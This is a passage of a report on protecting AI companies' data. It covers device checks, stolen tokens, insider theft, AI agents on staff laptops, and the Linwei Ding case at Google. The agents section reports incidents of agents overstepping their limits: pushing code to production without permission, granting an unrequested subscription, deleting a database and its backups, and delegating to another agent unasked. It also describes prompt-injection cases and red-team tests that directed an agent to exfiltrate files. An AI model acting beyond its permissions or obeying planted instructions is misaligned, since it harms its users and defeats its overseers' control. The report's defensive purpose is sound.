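6. The login server issues a short-lived credential, or token, which the laptop presents with later requests. With **token binding**, the token works only alongside proof that the laptop holds a particular private key.

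The device certificate lets the policy engine look up the company's records on the laptop, but it doesn't grant access by itself. Google's proxy repeats the authorisation check on every request, so a laptop can lose access partway through a session.

In a draft NIST report, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) generally recommend that tokens last no more than an hour. Anthropic uses the same interval for logins to privileged cloud accounts. Carlucci and colleagues include hardware security keys among the controls they assume a typical frontier developer has, based partly on what Anthropic and OpenAI have published, but they caution that not every company necessarily uses them.

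The company doesn't need to apply the strictest policy everywhere. Google gives each device a trust tier and each resource a minimum tier, as a second paper titled *BeyondCorp* describes (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016). A device can open a resource only if its tier meets the resource's minimum. An AI company might put calendars in the lowest tier, research code in the middle one, and systems that handle weights in the highest. Google also gives more trusted devices shorter-lived credentials and checks more often that the user is present, so keeping most laptops in lower tiers interrupts most staff less often.

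### Three cases under one policy

Suppose the code repository accepts only enrolled laptops with approved startup software. The laptops must install critical patches within two days, RAND's deadline at SL3. Users log in with a security key. Their login tokens last an hour and work only with a cryptographic key in the laptop's chip.

| Check | Healthy laptop | Enrolled laptop missing an overdue critical patch | Token stolen from a healthy laptop and replayed elsewhere |
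|---|---|---|---|
| Device certificate | Passes | Passes | Fails if the server requires proof with every request |
| Attestation | Passes | May pass, because the old software is genuine | Doesn't run again during the session |
| Health check | Passes | Fails | May pass, because the records describe the healthy laptop |
| Security key | Passes | Passes | Doesn't run again during the session |
| One-hour limit | User renews the token | Laptop gets no token for the repository | Ends the access within an hour |
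| Token binding | Passes | Laptop gets no token for the repository | Fails when the server next asks for proof |

The healthy laptop gets in, whatever its user intends.

Only the health check detects the unpatched laptop. Under the policy that Osborn and colleagues describe, a laptop missing minor patches might lose access to some applications, while one missing a critical patch might reach only the services needed to repair it. The researcher can then install the update and get back to work without calling anyone. Google's systems usually enforced a change in access in less than a second, but could take several minutes when they had to poll another system for information.

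The health check won't catch a laptop that is still within its two days, or one with a flaw that nobody has discovered. If a known flaw has no patch, administrators can block the affected devices directly. Google blocked devices that might have been exposed to Stagefright, a flaw in Android, before they could request access.

A stolen token is the hardest case because the login has already succeeded. *Microsoft 365 Token-Replay Attacks Compromise 97 Accounts at 79 Organizations* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports such attacks. The attackers needed no passwords, according to *Microsoft 365 accounts compromised at 79 organizations, no passwords needed* (Markovic, 2026). A security key doesn't help here because the server accepts the token as proof that the user has already touched the key.

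A one-hour token stolen at a random moment has 30 minutes left on average. If that token opened the weight files, the thief would have nearly enough time to copy a compressed one-terabyte model at 1 gigabit per second. With an egress limit of 1 megabit per second, the thief would get only 225 megabytes in that time. Expiry helps less if the thief also takes a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that a device exchanges for new tokens. The company can try to cancel stolen tokens, but Galluzzo and Regenscheid warn that cancellation can't always take effect immediately, because some systems accept any token that has a valid signature and hasn't expired.

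Token binding closes much of this gap. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) explains how Google Chrome does it. The laptop's chip creates a key pair for the session, and the website issues cookies that expire quickly. To get a new cookie, the browser must prove it still has access to the private key, so a stolen cookie works only until it expires. Requiring this proof with every request is stricter and would stop a stolen cookie from working on another device at all.

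Ackerman and colleagues argue that software alone can't reliably prevent cookie theft, because sophisticated malware can read the files and memory where a browser keeps its cookies. They report a significant reduction in session theft where Google used the new method, but give no figures. Google announced in May, in *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026), that the feature was on by default for Workspace customers using Chrome on Windows.

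In April, the developers were still working on extending the protection through single sign-on, where one login opens many applications. Until they finish, a company's login page might have a well-protected session while the applications behind it still use ordinary cookies that can be stolen. Chrome's method also creates a new key at login, so it shows that a session has stayed on one machine, but not that the machine belongs to the company. The company still needs device certificates to verify that.

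### Turning on the checks

A company that switches on all these checks at once will probably lock out many of its staff. Google first ran software on employees' devices that recorded which connections the new rules would block, without blocking them. Ward and Beyer report that a device became a candidate for enforcement once more than 99.9% of its traffic had complied for 30 days in a row. It then had to work under enforcement for another 30 days before Google treated it as ready for the new network. Users who had problems could switch back to recording only.

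The people who repair the access system also need a way in when it breaks. Google lets a very small group of maintainers restore an earlier, known-good set of device records in an emergency. An attacker would value that power highly, so an AI company should protect the accounts that have it as carefully as the accounts that can access model weights.

### Enrolment and account recovery

An attacker who can enrol their own machine can get past a device check without stealing a laptop. In the Microsoft 365 attacks, the intruders also registered 48 of their own devices with Entra, Microsoft's identity service. A policy that accepts any registered device would accept those, possibly long after the stolen tokens had expired.

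A login should therefore never be enough to enrol a device. Technicians can issue certificates only to laptops that are in front of them and whose serial numbers are already in the asset register. For laptops that will reach the weights, a second technician can approve the enrolment. The private key should stay in the security chip, because malware may be able to copy one stored in an ordinary file. As a partial safeguard against copying, Google's system lowers the trust tier if a certificate turns up on a second machine whose other identifiers don't match.

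Osborn and colleagues warn that errors in a tiny fraction of the register's records could lock hundreds or even thousands of employees out of their applications. They found that staff mistyped serial numbers and that repairs moved parts between machines, leaving records that described two devices at once. Google (2019) audited its whole fleet before introducing BeyondCorp and continues to run smaller audits.

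Account recovery is a way round these checks. An employee who has lost both their laptop and security key can't pass them, so the help desk has to restore their access. A caller who convincingly impersonates that employee may be given a new key.

The company can make recovery rare enough to handle carefully by giving each employee two security keys. Suppose 2,000 employees each have a 5% chance of losing a key in a given year. With one key each, about 100 people a year would need help. With two keys each, only about five would lose both, if the losses are independent. Employees should keep the spare somewhere else so that they don't lose both keys in the same bag. With so few cases, employees can come to an office and show identification to someone who knows them. If someone can't travel, the help desk can call back on a number already on file, ask the employee's manager to confirm the request,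 and restore only low-tier access at first. No single help desk worker should be able to reset the login of someone with access to model weights.

Attackers also impersonate the help desk. *IT Help Desk Impersonation Lets Hackers Bypass MFA* (Paganini, 2026) describes attackers who posed as IT staff, stole Microsoft 365 sessions, copied data and demanded money. Employees need a simple way to check that a caller is from IT, such as hanging up and dialling the help desk number in the company directory.

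### Contractors and automated jobs

Contractors often arrive with their own laptops, and a manager may ask for an exception so that they can start at once. Lending them a company laptop is usually better. If that isn't practical, the company can restrict the contractor's device to the lowest tier. When Google had to make exceptions for services that weren't ready for the new rules, it gave each exception a named owner and an expiry date that software enforced. The exceptions still complicated the system and made it harder to explain why somebody's access had failed.

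Automated jobs often run with nobody present to touch a security key, so programmers often save a long-lived access key in a file. Anyone who copies that file may be able to use the key from anywhere for months. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) reports that data collected by credential-stealing malware includes reusable session tokens and keys for AI services.

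A safer arrangement is for the server running the job to identify itself with a key in its own security chip and receive a short-lived token for one task. A 90-day training run with one-hour tokens would need 2,160 of them, so software has to handle the renewals. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend that refresh tokens for automated use come with device registration and monitoring for signs of theft. They also suggest accepting automated requests only from known network addresses, so that a copied key fails elsewhere. (AI agents need identities separate from those of the employees they work for.)

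### Health reports from a compromised laptop

An intruder who controls a laptop's operating system may be able to make its management software report that every patch is in place. *BeyondCorp* (King, Janosko and colleagues, 2018) observes that any security capability is only as secure as the other systems it trusts. A health check that relies on the laptop's own reports therefore can't reliably detect the compromise.

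Attestation is harder to fake because the chip signs the startup record. But like verified boot, it covers only startup, so malware that arrives later may leave the record unchanged. Restarting the laptop produces a new record but doesn't necessarily remove the malware.

The company can check the laptop's reports against other sources. Google uses vulnerability scanners and network equipment as well as software on the device, and may require all the sources to agree before it grants a high trust tier. It also reassesses a device that stops sending updates. These checks make reports harder to falsify, but an intruder who leaves the patches and security software alone doesn't need to falsify them.

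An intruder with malware on an employee's laptop can use the device's private key without copying it. The chip doesn't release the key, but it signs requests from software running on the laptop, so the malware can work through the employee's session for as long as it stays there. To shut the intruder out, the company has to cut off the laptop and end its sessions. After the TanStack attack, OpenAI isolated the affected systems and accounts, revoked user sessions and temporarily restricted the release of new code.

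### A malicious employee on an approved laptop

Device authorisation does not stop a malicious employee on an approved laptop. The certificate is genuine, the patches are current, and the right person touches the security key. If the employee's job includes reading the weights, the policy engine will correctly approve the request under its policy.

Borchert and colleagues list insider threats among the problems that zero trust addresses, because it doesn't trust insiders automatically. This is true in the limited sense that an employee in marketing can't reach the training cluster just by plugging into the office network, and a researcher can't open a project they don't belong to. But the policy engine checks whether somebody has permission, and it has little evidence about what they plan to do with the files. Galluzzo and Regenscheid state that their draft isn't a comprehensive defence against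 malware, compromised devices or insider threats.

Device checks force a dishonest employee to work on a machine that the company can monitor. Without them, the employee could log in from a home computer that has no data loss prevention (DLP) software and copy files unobserved. The login records also link each request to a particular laptop and security key, which makes it harder for the employee to claim afterwards that someone else used a stolen password. To stop the theft, the company has to limit what the employee can open, require a second person's approval, or detect the copying as it happens.

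## AI agents that run on staff devices

Device checks link a request to a particular laptop and user, but they don't show whether the person or an AI agent on the laptop made it. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. The employee gives it a task. The model then chooses an action, software carries it out and returns the result, and the two steps repeat until the task is finished. A coding agent might read a hundred files, install a package and upload its changes while the employee is at lunch.

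AI companies rely heavily on agents. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), an article by Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, reports that by July 2026 an internal agent system was writing more than half of the code the company submitted for review. That system runs on temporary machines, away from the company's production keys. By contrast, an agent on a laptop often runs under the employee's own account, so it can open their files, use their saved logins and reach the same parts of the network as the employee.

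### Telling the agent from the person

*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that when an agent uses a person's credential, every later log shows only the person. Suppose a researcher's account copies 40 internal documents to an outside site. The researcher may have stolen them, a malicious web page may have misled the agent, or the agent may have gone beyond its task. To find out which, investigators need to know what the researcher asked for and what the agent read, as well as what happened.

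| | What the user asked for | What the agent read | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent carries out its user's theft | The copying | Nothing unusual | Investigate the employee |
| Hidden instructions mislead the agent | An ordinary task | Text telling it to copy the files | Isolate the laptop, replace credentials, find the source of the text |
| The agent acts against its user's wishes | An ordinary task, perhaps with an explicit ban on copying | Nothing that explains the copying | Narrow the agent's permissions and retest it |

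These records can still mislead. A dishonest employee could plant the text and claim to be a victim, so investigators also need to know who wrote it.

A laptop's record of which program started which often reveals an agent at work, according to *Detecting Claude Cowork Insider Threat Activity* by DTEX, a company that sells insider-threat monitoring. A server that receives the agent's request has no such record. Attribution is even harder when one agent passes work to another, because each may have a valid identity while nothing connects the final action to a person's request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the attribution gap and cites a 2026 survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

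### Agents that carry out a theft

In mid-2026, DTEX tested whether a user could direct Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, to take company data. The researchers gave instructions through a phone app, which relayed them to the agent on a work computer. In one trial, the agent took 24 minutes to collect a summary of sales information using the browser's existing login and paste it into a draft email. In the other, it took 10 minutes to archive selected files and send them out through Anthropic's service. CyberScoop's *Your AI agent could become your biggest insider threat* reports that the researchers used simple prompts and exploited no software flaw.

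DTEX's software couldn't capture the prompts, because the researchers had entered them on a phone, and it couldn't directly observe which files the agent read. However, DTEX says in a separate summary that agents' activity is "highly observable" to tools that record behaviour on the computer. A company might therefore see that an agent had moved data without being able to establish who told it to. Accepting instructions only from managed devices would help, but staff could then no longer start a task from a personal phone.

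In the test, the agent had only the access its user had, and a dishonest employee could have copied the same files by hand. The agent mainly reduces the skill and attention that theft requires. It doesn't bypass a limit on the amount of data leaving the network, but documents about how to train a model are small enough to stay within that limit.

The hospitality company Dorsia is suing a former senior engineer, according to Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move*. Dorsia alleges that he used a Claude account the company paid for to plan his move to a rival, and ignored the chatbot's warnings against taking confidential information. The allegation involves planning with a chatbot rather than theft by an agent.

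### Agents that follow hidden instructions

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as a web page or file, and the agent follows them. This works because the model receives both the user's request and the page or file as text, and it can't always tell which text has authority. Clinton reports that attacks succeed less often as models improve, but that some still succeed.

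In October 2026 the security company Forever Security found a planted instruction file in a customer's Downloads folder. Coding agents look for such files to learn how to work on a project. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the file contained instructions to install a package already known to be malicious. Forever Security stopped the agent before any code ran, but couldn't determine how the file got there. In the company's own tests, similar files hijacked OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

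Instructions can also come from a genuine supplier. In December 2026, a developer found that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was returning text addressed to his AI agent. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the text asked for his login name, the address of his code repository, and the agent's task and operating instructions. He supplied none of this information, and there is no evidence that any agent did. Alibaba Cloud said the text was meant to counter suspected automated abuse and that it would stop sending such prompts.

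The connection had a valid security certificate, so checking where the text came from would not have revealed a problem. People may not catch it either. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a researcher who observes that agents treat suppliers' documentation as true and that the humans supervising them don't question it. A company can reduce the risk by reviewing instruction files as carefully as code and starting agents only in folders whose contents it controls.

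### Agents that act against their user's wishes

*Scheming in the wild* (2026) collects publicly reported incidents. In one, a coding agent running Google's Gemini sent code directly to a production repository without the user's permission, which its instructions required. In another, an agent asked to create a demonstration account used stored credentials to give the account a paid subscription that nobody had requested. These reports show that such incidents happen, but they don't establish how frequently.

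An AI agent can do damage faster than a human supervisor can step in. In April 2026, a mailing-list notice titled *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (Weinstein, 2026) relayed a report that an agent in the coding tool Cursor had deleted a company's database and its backups.

Clinton describes a harmless case at Anthropic in more detail. The company had built an agent to help with security incidents. It could read production logs, send Slack messages and draft documents, but it couldn't edit code. In November 2025 Anthropic replaced the agent's model with a newer one and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause and, with no human there yet, asked a coding agent to prepare a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live.

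Nobody had asked for this, and Anthropic later adopted it as regular practice. But the first agent could in effect propose code changes, because it could message an agent that was able to propose them. A company therefore has to treat each agent as having the powers of every agent it can contact. Human review kept the damage small, and would have done so whatever the newer model had tried to put into the code.

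### Controls and their cost in convenience

The company can give each agent an identity separate from its user's. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes delegated credentials that name both the person who authorised the work and the agent doing it. A repository could then let a researcher delete files but refuse the same request from her agent. But each internal application has to recognise the new credentials before staff can use agents with it. The company also has to decide who is responsible for the agent's mistakes. Clinton finds accountability most ambiguous where an agent uses someone's delegated identity in systems that the person isn't watching.

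An agent's permissions should cover one task and expire when that task ends. Clinton recommends removing dangerous actions from the agent's tools, so that it can draft an email but not send it, or search records but not delete them. Tasks will then sometimes stall, and an agent left working overnight may stop soon after the employee leaves. The method is weaker for coding agents, because an agent with a command line or an engineer's browser can do many things that aren't on its tool list.

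An isolated workspace limits some of that freedom. The agent works on a temporary machine that holds the project's files but no valuable credentials. When it needs an outside service, a proxy that it can't alter attaches the real credential and blocks any destination the company hasn't approved. Clinton considers the list of approved destinations the strongest control against prompt injection, since it stops a misled agent from sending data anywhere else. Data can still leak through an approved destination. In DTEX's test, the archive left through Anthropic's service, which a company using Claude would normally have to allow.

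Isolation software has its own flaws. OECD's *Claude Code AI Sandbox Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Developer Data* (2026) records that, for more than five months, the software confining Claude Code had weaknesses that could expose credentials and source code. Anthropic has since fixed them. Isolation also inconveniences employees, because the agent can't use the files and browser sessions on their laptops, and employees must request access to each new site.

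Approval prompts interrupt people the most. If an agent asks for approval 60 times a day and each answer takes 20 seconds, its user loses 20 minutes and will probably stop reading the requests. The user also has to understand them, and CommonsWare's *Coding Agents and Developer Security* (2026) expresses doubt that a programmer can reliably work out what an arbitrary block of code does. Companies should save prompts for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data, publishing code or sending files outside the company. Requiring the user's approval may stop a misled agent, but it won't stop a user who is stealing data, so sensitive exports should also need a second person's approval.

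Logs should identify both the user and the agent, and include the instruction, what the agent read, and each action and its result. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) notes that the minimum fields in one draft internet standard omit details such as the recipient, so a log could meet that minimum and show that an agent had sent an email without showing to whom. The paper also recommends checking the log against a record that the agent doesn't write. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a separate program that would create such a record by signing and recording every request that needs a credential. The program would still depend on the agent's own software to report edits to local files.

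Full logging reduces employees' privacy more than it takes up their time. Prompts can contain personal matters and unpublished research, so the company has to restrict who can read the logs. Coverage also varies by product. Cowork can stream its actions, along with the user's identity, to a company's monitoring system, but as of July 2026 those actions didn't yet appear in Anthropic's formal audit logs.

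If the approved agent is too slow or restricted, staff will connect one that the company can't see. Clinton blames slow official routes for most unapproved use. It makes sense to give agents easy access to calendars and ordinary documents, but ensure that an agent never inherits its user's access to model weights.

### Extending insider rules to AI models

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that the US government should treat AI models in sensitive settings as potential insiders. The paper comes from the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models. It defines insider risk as authorised access combined with actions that cause harm, whether or not anyone intended it. Models now have access to classified networks and can leak information, commit sabotage or make mistakes. Yet most existing rules refer to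 "a person" or "personnel", so insider programmes may not cover models. The paper recommends testing models adversarially in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that limit the harm if testing and monitoring fail.

An agent chooses its own steps, as Anthropic's incident agent did, so a programmer can't list in advance what it will do, as they could for a script. This distinguishes it from a faulty backup script, which this definition might also seem to cover. Supervising an agent's conduct is therefore reasonable even for someone who doubts that a model has intentions.

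In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for signatories to protect against insider threats, including theft or sabotage by models. They suggest that developers assess both models and employees for means, motive and opportunity. Their scheme leaves out accidental failures, which Pistillo and colleagues include, so a company that followed only this scheme might miss an agent that deleted a database by mistake.

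The leaders whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among AI security priorities. (One of the paper's authors co-founded a company that develops tools for overseeing agents.)

### What carries over from human vetting

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) compares human and AI insiders in more detail. Martin is a former head of the British agency that advises on protective security, and Mercer researches AI at the Alan Turing Institute. They divide personnel security into measures taken before an organisation trusts someone, measures taken afterwards, and foundations such as governance. They caution that many established practices have little evidence behind them, even when applied to people.

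Pre-employment checks are the insider-threat measure that applies least well to AI agents, because a model has no debts, suspicious travel or criminal associates. Martin and Mercer suggest loose substitutes, such as treating the developer's published description of a model as its CV and examining its training data in place of its associates. But employers check debts and associates to learn who could put pressure on an applicant. Anyone who can get text in front of an agent can try to influence it, so it is more useful for the company to ask what the agent will read.

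Testing can serve much of the purpose of vetting. An employer can give copies of an agent 3,000 staged chances to steal, which it couldn't do with a job applicant. If the agent misbehaved in 0.1% of tasks, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no failures, so a clean result suggests that the true rate is lower. That is weak reassurance for a large company, because if 2,000 employees each give their agents 50 tasks a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 100 incidents daily. The estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real work. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge the reverse problem, that a model which misbehaves in an artificial test won't necessarily do so in use.

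Two copies of one model are less likely than two employees to judge a request independently. If both copies read the same misleading file, they may well make the same mistake, so a copy of the requesting agent shouldn't count as the second approver in dual authorisation. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check each other, which should make shared mistakes less likely, but a human approver is safer for anything involving the weights.

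Companies should rescreen AI agents as well as staff, but on a different schedule. The SL5 Standard has companies rescreen people at fixed intervals, whereas a company should retest an agent whenever its model, instructions or tools change. Most known human insiders became threats after they joined, and Martin and Mercer see a parallel in models whose behaviour changes with new data or edited prompts. Anthropic's incident agent changed when it got a new model.

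Of the controls used against insider threats, monitoring transfers best from staff to AI agents, because a company can record everything an agent reads and does, which would be intolerable for a person. The company can also respond to an incident faster. Clinton cites a 2026 finding that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident, whereas an administrator can disconnect every Cowork agent from company systems with one switch.

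Measures that hold employees accountable work poorly on agents, because a company can't discipline an agent or deter it by threatening to dismiss it. It may also be unclear whether two sessions involve the same agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, avoids this problem by using signed credentials that lead back to a responsible human. On a laptop, that person will usually be the employee who started the agent. The company should still check what the agent read before blaming the employee, who may have honestly given an approved tool an ordinary task.

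## Detecting theft on laptops and staff accounts

A dishonest employee on an approved laptop passes every check at login, and so does an intruder or a misled AI agent acting through that employee's account. The company therefore has to detect the theft from activity after login. Besides EDR and DLP software, it can use behavioural analytics, which compares an account's activity with what is normal for that account. Together these tools produce far more records than people can read, so the hard part is picking out the few that matter.

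### How EDR works

An EDR sensor is a program that runs with high privileges on each laptop. The operating system notifies it when a program starts, a file changes, a network connection opens or somebody logs in. For each event, the sensor records the time, the user, the program and what started it. It sends these records to a server within seconds, so an intruder who later deletes files from the laptop can't delete the server's copy.

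The server compares the records with a set of rules. The simplest rules match the fingerprints of known malware. Behavioural rules describe suspicious sequences, such as a word processor opening a command line, which then downloads a program. Statistical models score sequences that no rule covers, based on past attacks and ordinary activity.

Suppose a poisoned Python package starts on a researcher's laptop, and the company's system raises an alert at 70 points. Python starting earns no points, because it happens all day. When Python opens the file that holds the browser's cookies, the score rises to 40. When it contacts an internet address that no other laptop in the company has ever used, the score reaches 70 and the system raises an alert. Neither event would have done so alone. (The points are invented, and commercial products use more complicated scores.)

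An analyst on the security team, or at an outside firm that covers nights and weekends, then opens the alert. They look at the chain of programs that led to it, check whether other laptops show the same pattern, and often ask the user what they were doing. Most alerts have an innocent explanation, so the analyst closes them and may adjust the rule. If an alert looks real, the analyst passes it to the people who handle incidents.

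To isolate the laptop, the analyst sends a command to the sensor, which blocks every network connection except its own link to the EDR server. The analyst can still stop programs and collect files over that link. The company also has to end the employee's sessions, in case malware has copied the tokens. Isolation doesn't stop the employee from deleting files or copying them to an external drive, so the company should also lock the laptop if it suspects the employee.

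Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software is much better at finding intruders than dishonest employees. An intruder usually has to run unfamiliar programs or use familiar ones in unusual ways. An employee can steal documents with a note-taking app and a browser, without doing anything that looks like an attack.

### DLP and behavioural analytics

DLP software has to recognise sensitive data before it can protect it. It can use context, such as a file's label, its author or the folder it came from. It can also search the content for code names or text that matches a confidential document.

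To match text, the software splits each confidential document into overlapping runs of words and stores a fingerprint of each run. With runs of eight words, a 300-word passage yields 293 fingerprints. Most will still match if someone pastes the passage into another program and changes a few words. Screenshots are harder to match because the software first has to recognise the letters in the picture. When the software finds a match, it can record or block the transfer, warn the user or ask for a reason.

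Model weights contain no keywords for data loss prevention (DLP) software to search for, but the files are enormous and come in a few recognisable formats. DLP software can't read a file that a user has encrypted, so the company has to judge large uploads by their size and destination.

Behavioural analytics software starts with a baseline of normal activity for each account. Suppose a researcher opens about 40 internal documents on a normal day, with a standard deviation of 15. If she opens 130 in one day, she is (130 − 40)/15 = 6 standard deviations above her average. She may be stealing documents or may have just joined a new project. The software therefore also compares her activity with that of colleagues in similar jobs and checks for other unusual events around the same time.

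Some useful tests compare two records that should agree. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes one that Google called the "Impossible Location Signal". It would alert the security team if an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another. The indictment concerns Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whose theft went unnoticed for more than a year and a half.

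### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in May 2019 to work on software for the data centres that train its AI models. His job gave him access to confidential material about the company's chips and the systems that link thousands of them together. According to The Wire China's detailed account of the trial, he took extensive notes in Apple's Notes app from his first day. Over time he began routinely copying text and screenshots from Google's internal site into the app on his company MacBook.

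In 2021 and early 2022 a recruiter put Ding in touch with six companies in China. On 21 May 2022 he converted 129 notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google account. He first spoke to the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, that same month. He converted and uploaded more notes in each of the next two months, bringing the total to nearly 600 documents. The uploads continued until 2 May 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's final count as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages.

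Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer in June 2022, at about $14,800 a month. While still a Google employee, he was in China from late October 2022 until March 2023 and met investors there for Rongshu. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for managing large groups of AI chips. He never told Google about either company.

Ding then applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme. In August he uploaded a product demonstration video from his work computer to his personal account and let anyone with the link view it. Prosecutors said the video showed Google's technology. They also said he invented an email address for a Google vice-president to serve as his reference, and downloaded voice-changing software to his work laptop the day before MiraclePlus was due to phone the supposed vice-president. On 24 November 2023 he presented Zhisuan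 to investors in Beijing.

Google first became suspicious in early December, after Ding uploaded 66 more files from China to a second personal account. Some contained information about Google employees, so the company suspected he might be planning to recruit them. On 8 December an investigator spoke to him by video. It was one in the morning in Beijing, and the investigator later testified that the room was very dark and that Ding did not seem to be in the office. Ding said he wasn't looking for another job. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files in his possession, and the investigator closed the case.

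While Ding was in China, an intern scanned his badge at Google's offices, at his request, so that he would appear to be at work. The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the mismatch between the badge scans and his laptop's network address, which should have shown that he was in China.

A tip from outside the company exposed Ding. He resigned on 26 December. Two nights later, somebody told Google about the presentation in Beijing, and the company suspended his network access within an hour. The next morning he entered the campus with a guest badge, tried repeatedly to log in, and deleted thousands of PDF files from his laptop. Google locked the laptop about half an hour after the deletions. Investigators then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, the first of which he had made 587 days before. Google referred the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024. Agents searched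 his home the next day, the day before he was booked to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

#### Which controls should have caught him

| What Ding did | What should have caught it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Copied internal documents and screenshots into Notes | Narrower access to documents; alerts on bulk copying | The copying was part of a long-standing habit |
| Uploaded 129 PDFs in one day, then hundreds more | DLP that compares text; a block on personal cloud accounts | Google logged the uploads but did not notice them |
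| Worked for a Chinese company and founded another | Questions about outside work; checks on long stays abroad | He disclosed neither company |
| Shared a demonstration video from his work computer | DLP on uploads and public links | Logs recorded the sharing |
| Installed a voice changer | Application allowlisting; EDR | Logs later showed him deleting it |
| Had a colleague scan his badge | Comparison of badge and login locations | Google had this test, but it did not expose him |
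| Uploaded 66 files in December 2023 | DLP | Google detected this but closed the case |
| Deleted files after losing network access | Locking the laptop and the account together | The lock came after the deletions |

Google had its best chance to stop him during the uploads in the second row. Matt Linton, of Google's security team, testified that the copying removed details the company's upload monitoring relied on, such as a document's author and source folder. *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told* (Eslinger, 2026) reports similar testimony from a Google security manager. Software that compared the text itself would have been more likely to detect the uploads, though for the 4,374 screenshots it would also have needed to read text in images. Blocking uploads to personal accounts would have worked regardless of what the files contained.

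A baseline might not have helped detect the copying, because Ding had taken notes since he arrived. His sudden conversion of 129 notes into PDFs was a clearer change. Google logged this kind of activity, but among a huge number of other events. The Wire China reports that Santa, Google's allowlisting tool, contributed to about 3 trillion data points a day, while another system recorded 6 million uploads and downloads a day. At that rate, Google logged roughly 2 billion transfers during the year of the main thefts, and Ding's files made up fewer than one in a million of them.

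Volume doesn't explain what happened on 8 December, however. By then Google had a named employee who had moved company files to a personal account, and a search of his history would have found the rest three weeks earlier. An investigator who finds one suspicious transfer should look at the person's earlier transfers before accepting an explanation. (Departures deserve a similar review, which Ding's resignation alone would have triggered.)

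Access was another weakness, though the two sides disagreed about how widely the documents were available. Prosecutors had to show that Google took reasonable measures to protect its secrets, and the indictment states that only staff whose duties related to the material could open it. Ding's lawyers argued that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Even perfect access limits would have let Ding open the documents he needed for his work.

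#### The verdict and sentence

Ding pleaded not guilty. His lawyers described the files as personal notes, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the alleged secrets to anyone or opened them after uploading them. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury found him guilty of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, after deliberating for about three hours.

On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned all seven espionage verdicts because the evidence didn't show that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade secret convictions stand. The judge considered the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The case is therefore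 weaker evidence of state espionage than it seemed when Gekker and colleagues cited the conviction, but it raises more concern about detection, because a disorganised thief went unnoticed for so long.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year in prison minus a day, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports restitution of nearly $190,000 and a fine of $2,500, but *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) reports a fine of $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (MLex). *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him in October.

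### Why most alerts are false

As with screening applicants, even an accurate detector mostly flags honest people, so it isn't clear that Google should have set its alarms to go off more easily.

Suppose a company has 3,000 staff who each work 250 days a year, and two of those 750,000 person-days involve a theft. A detector that catches 80% of thefts and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary person-days would raise about 750 false alerts and 1.6 true ones a year, so only one alert in 470 would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold would still leave 75 false alerts, or about 47 for every theft caught.

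An analyst can read 750 alerts at three a day, but after closing hundreds of false ones, they might close the real one too. Companies also run many detectors at once. Fifty with the same false alert rate would raise about 150 false alerts a day if they rarely flagged the same events.

| Detector | False alerts a year | Thefts caught a year | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 staff, 0.1% false alarms | 750 | 1.6 | 1 in 470 |
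| All 3,000 staff, 0.01% false alarms | 75 | 1.6 | 1 in 48 |
| Only the 200 people with valuable access, 0.1% false alarms | 50 | 1.6, if both thieves are among them | 1 in 32 |
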